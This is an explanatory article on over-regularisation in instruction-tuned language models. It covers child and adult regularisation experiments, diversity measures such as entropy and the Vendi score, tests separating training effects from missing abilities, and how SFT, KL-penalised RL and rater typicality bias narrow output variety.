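# Over-regularisation in instruction-tuned language models

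## What over-regularisation means and how variety is measured

Over-regularisation means using a dominant form or answer more often than the source language or population does, even though the alternatives are acceptable. Linguists first described it in children. Researchers now study a similar pattern in instruction-tuned language models, the chat assistants and agents that developers make by training a text predictor to follow instructions and please raters. These models give less varied output than they did before that training.

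In an early example from 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and 25 jokes accounted for more than 90% of the replies. A thousand people would be unlikely to rely on so few. The cause is unclear because the study didn't compare ChatGPT with an untuned model. Later training may have narrowed a wider repertoire, or it may mostly have removed failed puns and garbled punchlines, which add variety that no user wants. Or the model may never have learned to make up jokes, and could only repeat the ones most common in its training text. Measuring how much each of these causes contributes to the sameness in tuned models is harder than it looks.

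The pattern is less visible in grammar. English speakers say both "I think that she left" and "I think she left", and linguists call such alternatives variants. A model that always included "that" would still write correct sentences, so a reader of one answer would notice nothing odd. Detecting the difference would require counting how often the model includes "that" across many answers and comparing the rate with people's.

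### How a base model becomes a tuned model

A base model has learned only to predict text. At each position in the training data, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Average loss over the whole collection is lowest when the model's probabilities match the rates at which writers continued the text in each context. If writers drop "that" in 60 of 100 similar sentences, the model should give dropping it a probability of 60%. This objective therefore favours keeping variants at their natural rates. It does not train the model to be useful, so a base model may continue a question with four more questions, as in an exam paper.

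Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-word loss but replaces the data with example answers to instructions. The model now learns to match how often each word comes next in those examples. Examples written by contractors following one style guide, or by an older model, will probably vary less than web text.

In the next stage, preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model toward answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty from the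 reward, a term that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the base model (in practice, often its SFT version). DPO builds the same restraint into its loss. The weight of the penalty is β, so when β is small, the reward mostly determines how the model changes. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems or programs that must pass tests. The result of these stages is a tuned model.

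Developers have good reasons to want consistent answers from a model. A customer who asks twice about a refund should hear the same rule twice, and software that reads the model's output needs the same format each time. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon does little good if the tenth attempt succeeds. But pressure for consistency can also affect requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a character's name in a story, and a second user loses something by getting the same name as the first.

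### From "goed" to invented languages

English-speaking children often say "goed" for a while, even after they have used "went" correctly. One common explanation is that the child cannot retrieve the exception in time and falls back on the rule. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) point out in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* that the error passes because the adults around the child keep using only "went" as the past tense of "go". In this familiar sense of over-regularisation, a rule displaces an exception and the result is wrong. The sense that matters for language models is closer to what happens when a learner hears several forms with no rule for choosing among them.

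Researchers studied a deaf boy they called Simon, whose parents were his only source of American Sign Language. Both parents had learned it after the age of 15 and used many of its grammatical forms inconsistently. Simon took whichever form his parents used most and used it almost every time. One of these forms was a handshape for vehicles that is not typical of the language, which makes it unlikely that he was learning the correct forms from somebody else.

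Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught 40 adults an invented language of 51 words. The adults watched filmed scenes, such as a bowling ball hitting a pin, and heard a sentence describing each one. The only irregular part of the language was a determiner, a small word like English "the" that came after the noun. It followed 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of nouns, depending on the group. The experimenters left it out at random, so learners couldn't predict it from context. After six sessions of under half an hour each, the adults described new scenes. On average, they used the determiner about as often as they had heard it.

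This is frequency matching. It also appears in an older kind of experiment, in which people predict which of two lights will flash next. If light A flashes 70% of the time, at random, most adults soon guess A on about 70% of trials. They are then right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas someone who always guessed A would be right 70% of the time. Regularising therefore produces more correct guesses, but matching is better for someone who wants to talk like the people around them.

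In the second 2005 experiment, by contrast, seven children aged about six heard the determiner after 60% of nouns in a smaller language, and five of them followed a fixed rule. One always used the determiner and four never did. Omitting it may still have been the more common form overall, because the experimenters had also taught the nouns on their own, without determiners. Counting those lessons, the children had heard a determiner with only 35% of nouns.

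The later study by Hudson Kam and Newport showed that adults also regularise when the input is inconsistent enough. Sixty adults heard a main determiner after 60% of nouns. For one group, the other 40% had no determiner. For the other groups, that 40% was split among 2, 4, 8 or 16 alternative determiners, so with 16, each followed only 2.5% of nouns. The group that heard no alternatives roughly matched its input. Adults who heard more alternatives used the main determiner more often, and those who heard 16 used it almost 90% of the time. Rarity alone did not explain this, because eleven other adults learned equally rare determiners fairly accurately when each always went with the same noun. In a simpler version with at most four alternatives, 19 of the 22 children who heard inconsistent input followed a strict pattern, compared with 2 of 12 adults.

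Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, removed the ambiguity about silence by always using one of two determiners, in a ratio of 67 to 33. Adults produced the more common determiner 67.5% of the time, and five- and six-year-olds produced it 85.8% of the time. In a second language with the same overall ratio, each noun always took the same determiner, and children produced the more common one 67.3% of the time. Young children in this experiment reduced only the variation that they could not predict.

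That result limits the analogy with language models. Saldana, Smith and colleagues (2021) stress in *Is regularization uniform across linguistic levels?* that natural variation is rarely random. English has "faster" but "more intelligent", and whether a speaker says "walking" or "walkin'" depends partly on who they are with. A child who regularises random variation loses no information, but a model that regularises variation like "walking" and "walkin'" loses a signal of formality or social group, and the experiments with random determiners do not justify that loss.

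### Memory, learning and the act of speaking

Hudson Kam and Newport suspected that regularisation comes from limits on memory. Forms that are rare and scattered are hard to retrieve, and a speaker who cannot retrieve them produces the common one instead. On this account, children regularise more than adults because they have more trouble retrieving the rare forms.

Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, separated the effect of memory load from the effect of language. Their 512 adult participants saw either coloured marbles drawn from containers or invented words naming objects, and had to keep track of either one or six containers or objects. Each container had two marble colours and each object had two names, in ratios from 5:5 to 10:0. The participants then produced a series of draws or names themselves. With one container, they matched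 the ratios they had seen. They removed 26% of the variation with six containers, 28% with one object, and 53% with six objects. The two effects were additive, so memory load increases regularisation even outside language, and linguistic material increases it independently of load.

When the same people estimated the ratios they had seen, their estimates did not show the regularity of their output, so they had registered the variation but not reproduced it. Related work also suggests that variation is lost in production. Ferdinand and colleagues cite seven experiments in which extra load during learning, rather than speaking, did not change how much adults regularised. Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024) found that load on working memory during production removes variation of every type, while biases in learning better explain how random variation becomes predictable. Children in the 2009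 study rarely said the rival determiners but rated them above forms they had never heard. In the 2005 study, however, children rated sentences without a determiner, which they had heard 40% of the time, no higher than sentences with a misplaced one. Even so, narrow output is weak evidence of narrow knowledge; linguists call this the distinction between performance and competence. *Probability matching vs over-regularization in language* (Perfors, 2012) reports that whether people match the ratios they saw or regularise also depends on what they think the experimenter wants.

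Nor does regularising require a weak memory. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When learners surpass their models*, describe a learner that does it through its update rule alone. Picture a ladder with rungs numbered from 0 to L. On rung i the learner uses form 1 with probability i/L. Each time the source uses form 1 the learner climbs a rung, and each time the source uses form 2 it steps down, staying put at either end. If the source uses form 1 with probability ν, and λ stands for ν/(1 − ν), then in the long run the learner is λ times as likely to be on any rung as on the one below it. Averaging i/L over the rungs with those weights gives its rate of using form 1:

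$$P = \frac{\lambda + 2\lambda^2 + \dots + L\lambda^L}{L\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^L)}.$$

If the source uses form 1 in 60% of cases, a learner whose ladder has 10 rungs above zero uses it 81% of the time, and one with 20 rungs uses it 90% of the time. Upward steps outnumber downward ones, so the learner spends most of its time near the top. The model is far simpler than a child or a neural network, but it shows that a learner can turn a modest majority in its input into nearly uniform output without any preference for rules.

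In machine learning, "regularisation" has an unrelated meaning. It is a penalty that developers add to the training loss, for instance on large parameter values, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. An engineer who calls a model over-regularised usually means that this penalty was too strong. The KL penalty is a regulariser in the engineer's sense, but it should counteract over-regularisation in the linguist's sense because it keeps a tuned model close to its base model.

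### Measuring variety

For a choice among known variants, the natural measure is Shannon entropy. If variant i has the rate p_i, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Ferdinand and colleagues define regularisation as a reduction in entropy. A speaker who keeps "that" 60% of the time and omits it 40% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits. At 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so a shift from the first pattern to the second removes about half of the variation. A speaker who never varies has an entropy of 0.

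Entropy can reveal a loss of variation that average rates miss. In the word-naming tasks, some participants settled on the majority word and others on the minority word, so the average rate hardly moved even though individuals were quickly losing variation. Averaging a model's choices over many prompts can hide the same loss. However, entropy is identical for 60/40 and 40/60 splits, so a careful study needs the rates as well.

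Variety can also depend on context. Suppose a language has four determiners with overall rates of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and any noun can take any of them. The entropy is 1.97 bits. Now suppose a speaker uses the first two only with one class of nouns and the last two only with another, at the same overall rates. The conditional entropy, which is the average entropy within each context, is now only 1 bit, although a plain count of the determiners would be unchanged.

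Free text has no fixed list of variants, so its variety is often measured by the share of n-grams that are distinct, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, average this share over single words, pairs and triples. For example, the three outputs "the old lighthouse", "the old lighthouse" and "the old harbour" contain nine words, four of them distinct, for a share of 0.44, and six pairs, three of them distinct, for a share of 0.5. Texts repeat more words as they get longer, so Guo and colleagues always compute the share on samples of 40,000 n-grams.

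Sentences can vary in wording without varying in meaning. "We moved the meeting to Friday" and "Friday is now our meeting day" have ten distinct words out of twelve and share no two-word sequence, but they convey the same news. "The killer was the butler" and "The killer was the nurse" have only five distinct words out of ten, but they give a detective story different endings. The first pair is more varied by word count, but only the second pair offers a reader a choice of plots.

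Sentence embeddings are an attempt to measure variety in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings are intended to have embeddings that lie close together. The distance between two sentences is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Guo and colleagues halve this distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, then average it over all pairs. If three answers have pairwise distances of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45, their diversity is 0.30. This average doesn't show that the two answers 0.05 apart are near-paraphrases.

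The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, converts the similarities between outputs into an effective number of different outputs. For n outputs, the calculation starts with an n-by-n table of the similarity between every pair, from 0 to 1, with 1 for each output compared with itself. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues sum to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy (using natural logarithms). Four answers score 1 if they are all identical, 4 if they are entirely unlike, and 2 if they form two identical pairs with nothing in common between the pairs. Partial similarity gives fractional scores. For example, two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. The score depends on the similarity measure, so it counts different wordings when similarity is based on word overlap and something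 closer to different ideas when it is based on embeddings.

The result of any diversity measure depends on which outputs are pooled. If a model answered each of a thousand prompts with its own fixed story, the stories would look diverse when compared across prompts, but a user who repeated one prompt would get the same story every time. Guo and colleagues measure diversity across inputs, while the joke count measured something close to diversity within a single input, and one can change without the other. Quality matters too. A network with random parameters produces strings of words with a very high share of distinct n-grams, as Guo and colleagues note, but this variety is useless. A fall in any of these scores after post-training may therefore mean that the model has lost good alternatives, or only that it produces less nonsense.

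## Tests that separate a training effect from a missing ability

A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the word is "swam". In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know of their language, from performance, which is what they actually say, slips included. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone who compares people with machines needs the same distinction, and illustrates it with infants and apes. Babies expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at one that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, but poor motor control hides this expectation when they drop their toys. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never speak, but that could be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim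 learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, and this failure was stronger evidence of a missing ability because his vocal tract could not explain it.

A language model that never uses some form could be like the babies or like Nim. Some linguists deny that models have a competence apart from their behaviour. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, understand Roni Katzir to argue that more time can help a person recover from a grammatical error but cannot help a model, because its next-word probabilities follow mechanically from its parameters and the preceding text. They reply that a few examples in the prompt, or room to write out some reasoning, often correct a model's errors. Reasoning models have since made Katzir's position harder to hold, because the same model can fail a problem with a short chain of reasoning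 and solve it with a longer one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without referring to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Most of the difficulty is then in working out which conditions are ideal for a particular model.

### Four causes of low variety

If a tuned model hardly ever uses a form that people use often, the base model may never have learned it. Alternatively, post-training may have made another form the default while leaving this one available on request, or it may have damaged the model's ability to produce the form at all. It is also possible that post-training removed mostly incorrect uses of the form.

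A test that separates a training effect from a missing ability has to compare the tuned model with the base model of the same family as well as with people, because post-training cannot have removed a form that the base model already lacked. The prompt must also give the base model a context in which speakers would use the form. Base models roughly match their training data, so a low rate on a generic prompt may only show that few people on the web write that way.

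Real gaps in base models can be very specific. BLiMP is a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on some BLiMP phenomena and scores well below chance on others, where the models usually give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. Random error would not produce scores that low, and a good average score hides them.

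The next test is to ask the tuned model for the form. A researcher can tell it to write as a particular group of speakers would and count how often the form appears. The researcher can also demand the form in every sentence, but this shows only whether the model can produce it. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher has to give them a few paragraphs by such speakers and let them continue the text.

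Recognition needs a separate test. For the omission of "that", a suitable pair would be "We were surprised she left" and "She left surprised us". Both omit "that", but English allows this only in the first. A model that guessed which sentence was grammatical would be right half the time.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measure default behaviour, behaviour on request and recognition at the same points in training, using opposed cultural values instead of grammatical forms. Their recognition prompt describes one viewpoint and asks which of two answers expresses it. This prompt differs only in its task from the one that tells the model to answer from that viewpoint, so they can separate "can't" failures from "won't" failures. They also show the two answers in both orders and average the results, so a habit of picking whichever comes first doesn't count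 as recognition.

### Measuring variety among acceptable answers

Detecting removed errors requires a different kind of measurement. In a preliminary experiment with Llama-3-8B, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned one, measured by the number of groups of answers with the same meaning. The tuned model's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality.

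Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only outputs that pass a quality check. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which describes some input and asks for any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs are the same if they return identical results on all the test inputs, however different their code looks. For K programs written for one task, the score is

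$$\text{Div} = \frac{\text{number of different behaviours among valid programs}}{K}.$$

Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, and the 30 that run show 24 different behaviours. Its score is 0.24. If 95 of the tuned model's 100 programs run and show 40 different behaviours, it scores 0.40. The tuned model is better for a user who wants many working programs, but its working programs repeat one another more, with 40 behaviours among 95 programs compared with 24 among 30.

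Comparing the percentage of distinct programs across samples of different sizes is unfair, because larger samples contain more repeats. A model that picks at random among ten programs will produce about 4.1 different ones in 5 draws, or 82%, and about 9.9 in 50 draws, or 20%. Shypula and colleagues encountered this problem and instead compared outputs in pairs. Two draws from that model differ 90% of the time, whatever the sample size. However, their formula for pairs, as printed, also counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken programs the other half would therefore score about 0.5, despite producing only one distinct working program.

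It is safer to measure variety only between pairs of valid outputs, and to report the share of outputs that are valid. If that share rises after post-training and the valid outputs differ as much as before, the lost variety came from errors. If the valid outputs also become more alike, the model has lost good alternatives too. Shypula and colleagues found some of each kind of loss in code.

Unlike a program, a sentence can't be tested by running it, so people have to judge whether it is acceptable. In western Pennsylvania and parts of Scotland, people say "the car needs washed" where others say "needs washing". A judge who marks this as a mistake will conclude that post-training removed an error, when it removed a feature of the dialect. The judges therefore have to speak the dialect being tested.

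### Three invented cases

The figures below are invented. They show how often people and models use a form when they have the chance, followed by the tuned model's score on a two-way recognition test, where guessing gives 50%. For "needs washed", the test pairs "The car needs washed" with "The car should washed", which even speakers of dialects that allow the first sentence would reject.

| Model family and form | People | Base | Tuned, by default | Tuned, on request | Tuned, recognition |
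|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaving out "that" | 60% | 57% | 8% | 55% | 96% |
| B: "needs washed" | 40% | 6% | 1% | 5% | 58% |
| C: "needs washed" | 40% | 38% | 2% | 4% | 55% |

Family A shows default narrowing. The base model scores close to people, the tuned model scores 49 points lower than the base model, and a request closes nearly all of that gap. A novelist can get natural dialogue by asking for it, but people who don't think to ask will get "that" in 92% of the places where it is optional.

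In family B, the tuned model is 39 points below people, and it was already 34 points below them before post-training. The gap therefore mainly reflects a missing ability, and the remedy would be more training text from people who talk this way.

The subtraction doesn't settle the matter by itself. The rate drops nearly sevenfold between people and the base model, then sixfold between the base model and the tuned one, so in proportional terms post-training looks almost as much to blame. The tuned model's recognition score favours a missing ability, since 58% is little better than guessing. Giving the base model the same recognition test would help show whether post-training had damaged an ability that the base model's low rate of use didn't reveal.

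Family C's tuned model looks almost the same as family B's, so studying only the tuned models would lead to the same diagnosis for both. But family C's base model used the form at nearly the human rate, and asking the tuned model for the form recovers almost none of that use. This is a loss of ability if the base model passes the recognition test. If the base model also scores about 55%, the test may be poor, or the base model may have been repeating common phrases without having learned where the form can go. Post-training would still have removed the model's ability to produce the form, but if the base model was only repeating phrases, it had no grasp of the grammar to lose.

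Researchers should also try more than a single request before they call an ability lost. They can add examples to the prompt or allow a longer chain of reasoning. Even if these attempts fail, the underlying mechanism may survive, so "loss of ability" describes only what a model can do when asked. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still gave wrong answers because memorised answers interfered with it.

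### What can spoil the comparison

Prompt format is the most common source of error when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. If the base model responds to a request for a story by writing more requests, its output doesn't show how varied its stories are. Format can also hide an ability. A base model may be unable to answer a false-belief test (a question about what a character wrongly thinks) in the required form, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probabilities the model assigns to the possible completions may still show the relevant competence. It is fairer to give both models the same opening text to continue.

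Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people beat models at subject–verb agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better. In studies of variety, however, a model may copy the examples, so a test in which every example leaves out "that" measures imitation.

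Sampling temperature can create or hide a difference between a base model and a tuned one. Temperature, T, raises each next-word probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so low values favour the most likely word. A 60/40 choice between two words becomes 69/31 at T = 0.5 and 88/12 at T = 0.2. A researcher who sampled the base model at 1 and the tuned model at 0.2 would see strong apparent over-regularisation even if post-training had changed nothing. Both models should run at the same temperature, and at T = 1 the sampled rates reflect the model's own probabilities.

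Text length is easier to control for. Samples of equal size are enough for comparing word counts, as in the work of Guo and colleagues. For a grammatical variant, the count should be divided by the number of places where the writer could have chosen between that variant and an alternative.

Register, the level of formality that suits an occasion, is harder to account for. English speakers leave out "that" more often in conversation than in reports. A tuned model that writes every answer like a report might leave it out at the correct rate for reports. Post-training would then have narrowed the model's range of registers without changing the grammar within each one. Trott's *Language models and language change* describes a comparison in which models reused stock sentence patterns much more than people did when summarising films. The gap was smaller for biomedical summaries, possibly because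 people also write those to a formula.

Small samples make rare forms look absent. A model that uses a form 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never using it in 50 opportunities. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 300 opportunities without any use. Recognition scores are also unreliable in small samples. Guessing gives a score of 58% or higher on 50 pairs about one time in six. The same score on 1,000 pairs would be clear evidence that the model has some knowledge, though not much.

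The result of a test also depends on whether the model is compared with a group or with one person. Suppose that six speakers in ten always leave out "that" and the other four always keep it. The group's omission rate is 60%, but no individual varies, and a model that always keeps "that" behaves like four of the ten. Trott makes a similar point about whole texts, that a million writers will look more varied than one model but would also look more varied than one writer. The group is the better comparison for an assistant that answers millions of users, because the assistant takes the place of many different writers. A model that imitates a single author should be compared with that author.

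Speakers of the dialect should also take the recognition test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against holding models to an inflated standard of human competence by dismissing people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's as ignorance. If speakers score 90% on the pairs, the model should be held to 90% too.

### Sentence probabilities and prompted judgments

Researchers can test recognition directly, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, or by prompting the model to say which sentence is better. The results often disagree. Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models from before 2024: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. For grammar, they used 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the direct test, a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence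 the higher probability. In the prompted test, they asked questions such as which of two numbered sentences was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

The direct method nearly always gave better scores. Prompted models did even worse when they had to judge one sentence at a time by answering "Yes" or "No". The two methods also agreed less as the task and wording moved further from simply continuing a text. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted judgment does not show that a model lacks a piece of grammar.

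A prompted judgment involves more steps, because the model has to interpret the question, apply the distinction to quoted sentences and turn the result into a digit. Predicting ordinary text gives it constant practice with "has" and "have" after "every child", but very little with these other steps. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call the extra steps task demands, a term from child psychology. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In word prediction and grammar, prompted questions generally gave worse results than direct readings, and the gap was widest for the smaller models. It also narrowed during the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. There were exceptions, such as the Pythia family, where the gap in grammar hardly changed with size and prompted answers stayed close to chance.

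Hu and Frank tested no tuned models, but their result matters for any comparison between base and tuned versions. Prompted judgments put the base model at a disadvantage, so a researcher who relies on them may report a competence gap when the base model has learned the grammar but can't answer questions about it. Lupyan (2025) describes this situation in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Probabilities from base models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but the models appear unable to make the judgment explicitly. In preliminary tests, models became able to explicitly separate grammar from meaning after fine-tuning on even a small set of instructions that contained no grammar judgments.

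Sentence probabilities can mislead readers about which sentences a tuned model recognises as grammatical. In the invented family A, the tuned model would give "I think that she left" a much higher probability than "I think she left", because it keeps "that" 92% of the time. This could be misread as evidence that the model treats the omission as an error, although it scores 96% on recognition. Comparing the probabilities of two acceptable variants measures which one the model habitually prefers. A test of recognition must compare two sentences that both leave out "that", one where English allows the omission and one where it does not.

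Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Researchers studying these models have to estimate rates from samples and test recognition with prompts.

### Linguistic analysis as an ability that tuning adds

Post-training can also add abilities. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 236 open-ended questions about language, logic and literature. In one question, a speaker announces a long backstory and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." To get full marks, a model must give both readings of "drop", as an invitation to tell the story and as a request to leave it out. Human experts scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer written by the question's author.

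On the 222 questions in the main comparison, the base version of Ministral 3 14B earned 2.5% of the available marks and the instruction-tuned version earned 34.9%. For DeepSeek V3, the base version scored 2.7% and the instruction-tuned version 40.5%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family, scored 49.1%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 72.3%. The Ministral base model left 22 of the 236 questions blank, but this explains little of its low score, because both base models still scored 2.9% when the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered.

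Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training is necessary for expert analysis of language, and that it adds such skills piecemeal. There is good evidence that post-training makes models far better at answering these questions when asked directly. The evidence about what the base models had already learned is weaker. The study tested only two base models, gave them shorter output limits than their tuned versions, and showed none of the models worked examples. A fairer test would have been to have the base models continue the opening of a linguist's essay on "Drop the lore man". Lupyan's observation that a little fine-tuning brings out explicit judgments suggests that some of the gain came from making existing knowledge usable.

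Explaining language is also different from using it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) treats explicit analysis as a separate layer of linguistic knowledge, and Lupyan mentions a five-year-old who talks very well but cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. A tuned model could perfectly explain when English speakers leave out "that" and still leave it out far less often than they do. Gains in analysis can also coincide with losses elsewhere. Foster and colleagues cite MultiBLiMP, which uses sentence probabilities to test grammatical agreement in 101 languages. Instruction tuning sometimes lowered scores on this test.

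## What the training objectives predict

Each stage of post-training optimises a mathematical objective, and solving for the optimum shows how varied the model's answers would be if training worked perfectly. That variety depends on where the example answers came from, the weight of the KL penalty, and whether raters have even a slight preference among acceptable answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies the mix in its examples

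A model that fitted its SFT examples perfectly would use each variant as often as it appears in the examples in the same context, so examples that vary less than human writing would make the model's output less varied too. Suppose people leave out optional "that" 60% of the time, and a developer takes 80% of its examples from an older model that leaves it out 10% of the time and the rest from people. The predicted rate after SFT is 20% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), which is two thirds lower than the human rate, even before any training on raters' preferences.

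Variety among answers to a single prompt can suffer more. If the data contain only one answer to each prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, and a model trained on the same data repeatedly can approach this by memorising the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, mention overfitting in SFT as one way that models lose diversity before preference tuning begins. We can't tell from the loss formula how much memorising affects answers to new prompts.

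### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

In the formulas below, π_base stands for the model at the start of preference tuning, whether or not it has been through SFT. For a given prompt, π(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

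The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models. It is zero when they assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Some papers use the inverse, 1/β, for which a large value means a weak penalty.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of where the maximum lies. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

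where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the π_base terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*, which is also the optimum for DPO.

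The constant Z disappears when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Perfect training therefore multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β.

### Small gaps and exact ties

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows how large this factor can get. If one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another and β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, the factor is e^100, or about 10^43. If β is 0.1, the same gap gives a factor of only 2.7. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

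A much smaller reward gap can still change grammar. Suppose the starting model keeps "that" 40% of the time, and the reward is 0.01 higher when it does. The optimal model keeps "that" 64% of the time if β is 0.01 and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.001.

If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at any β. For example, a 70/30 split between two variants that the reward model scores equally would stay at 70/30 however weak the penalty. The formula therefore predicts over-regularisation only where the rewards differ.

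Reinforcement learning on maths problems often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In one of his examples, three right answers start at 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones at 25% each. In the limit, the right answers rise to 20%, 44% and 36%, and the wrong ones fall to zero. Entropy falls from 2.26 to 1.52 bits, but this loss is desirable because it removes only errors and leaves the right answers in the same proportions to one another.

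GX-Chen and colleagues include equal rewards among the settings that lead to collapse, and they repeat the point in the 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They think every high-reward answer should have a high probability. If two correct answers earn the same reward and the starting model makes one 15 times as likely as the other, the optimum does too, so the rarer answer stays rare. This is a fair criticism of training meant to discover new solutions, but the imbalance came from the starting model, so it isn't evidence that post-training narrowed the range of answers.

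### When raters favour familiar text

Exact ties may be uncommon, because people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues, who later use the idea to justify a prompting method called verbalized sampling, model this typicality bias by adding a term to the reward:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y).$$

The log-probability under the base model stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give it. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the added term into π_base(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum already contains one factor of π_base(y), so

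$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to π_base raised to the power γ. This is like sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but over whole answers instead of single words. Any positive α makes the most likely of these answers even more likely. Raters could cause over-regularisation this way even if they had no opinion about grammar.

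Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters often found the answer with the higher average log-probability per token more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. As an answer's log-probability relative to the other answer in its pair rose from one standard deviation below the mean difference to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

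Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Base models give low probabilities to clumsy or garbled sentences, which raters have good reason to find less helpful, so some of the measured bias could be a dislike of bad writing. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models, which gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They didn't hold correctness constant in this check, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

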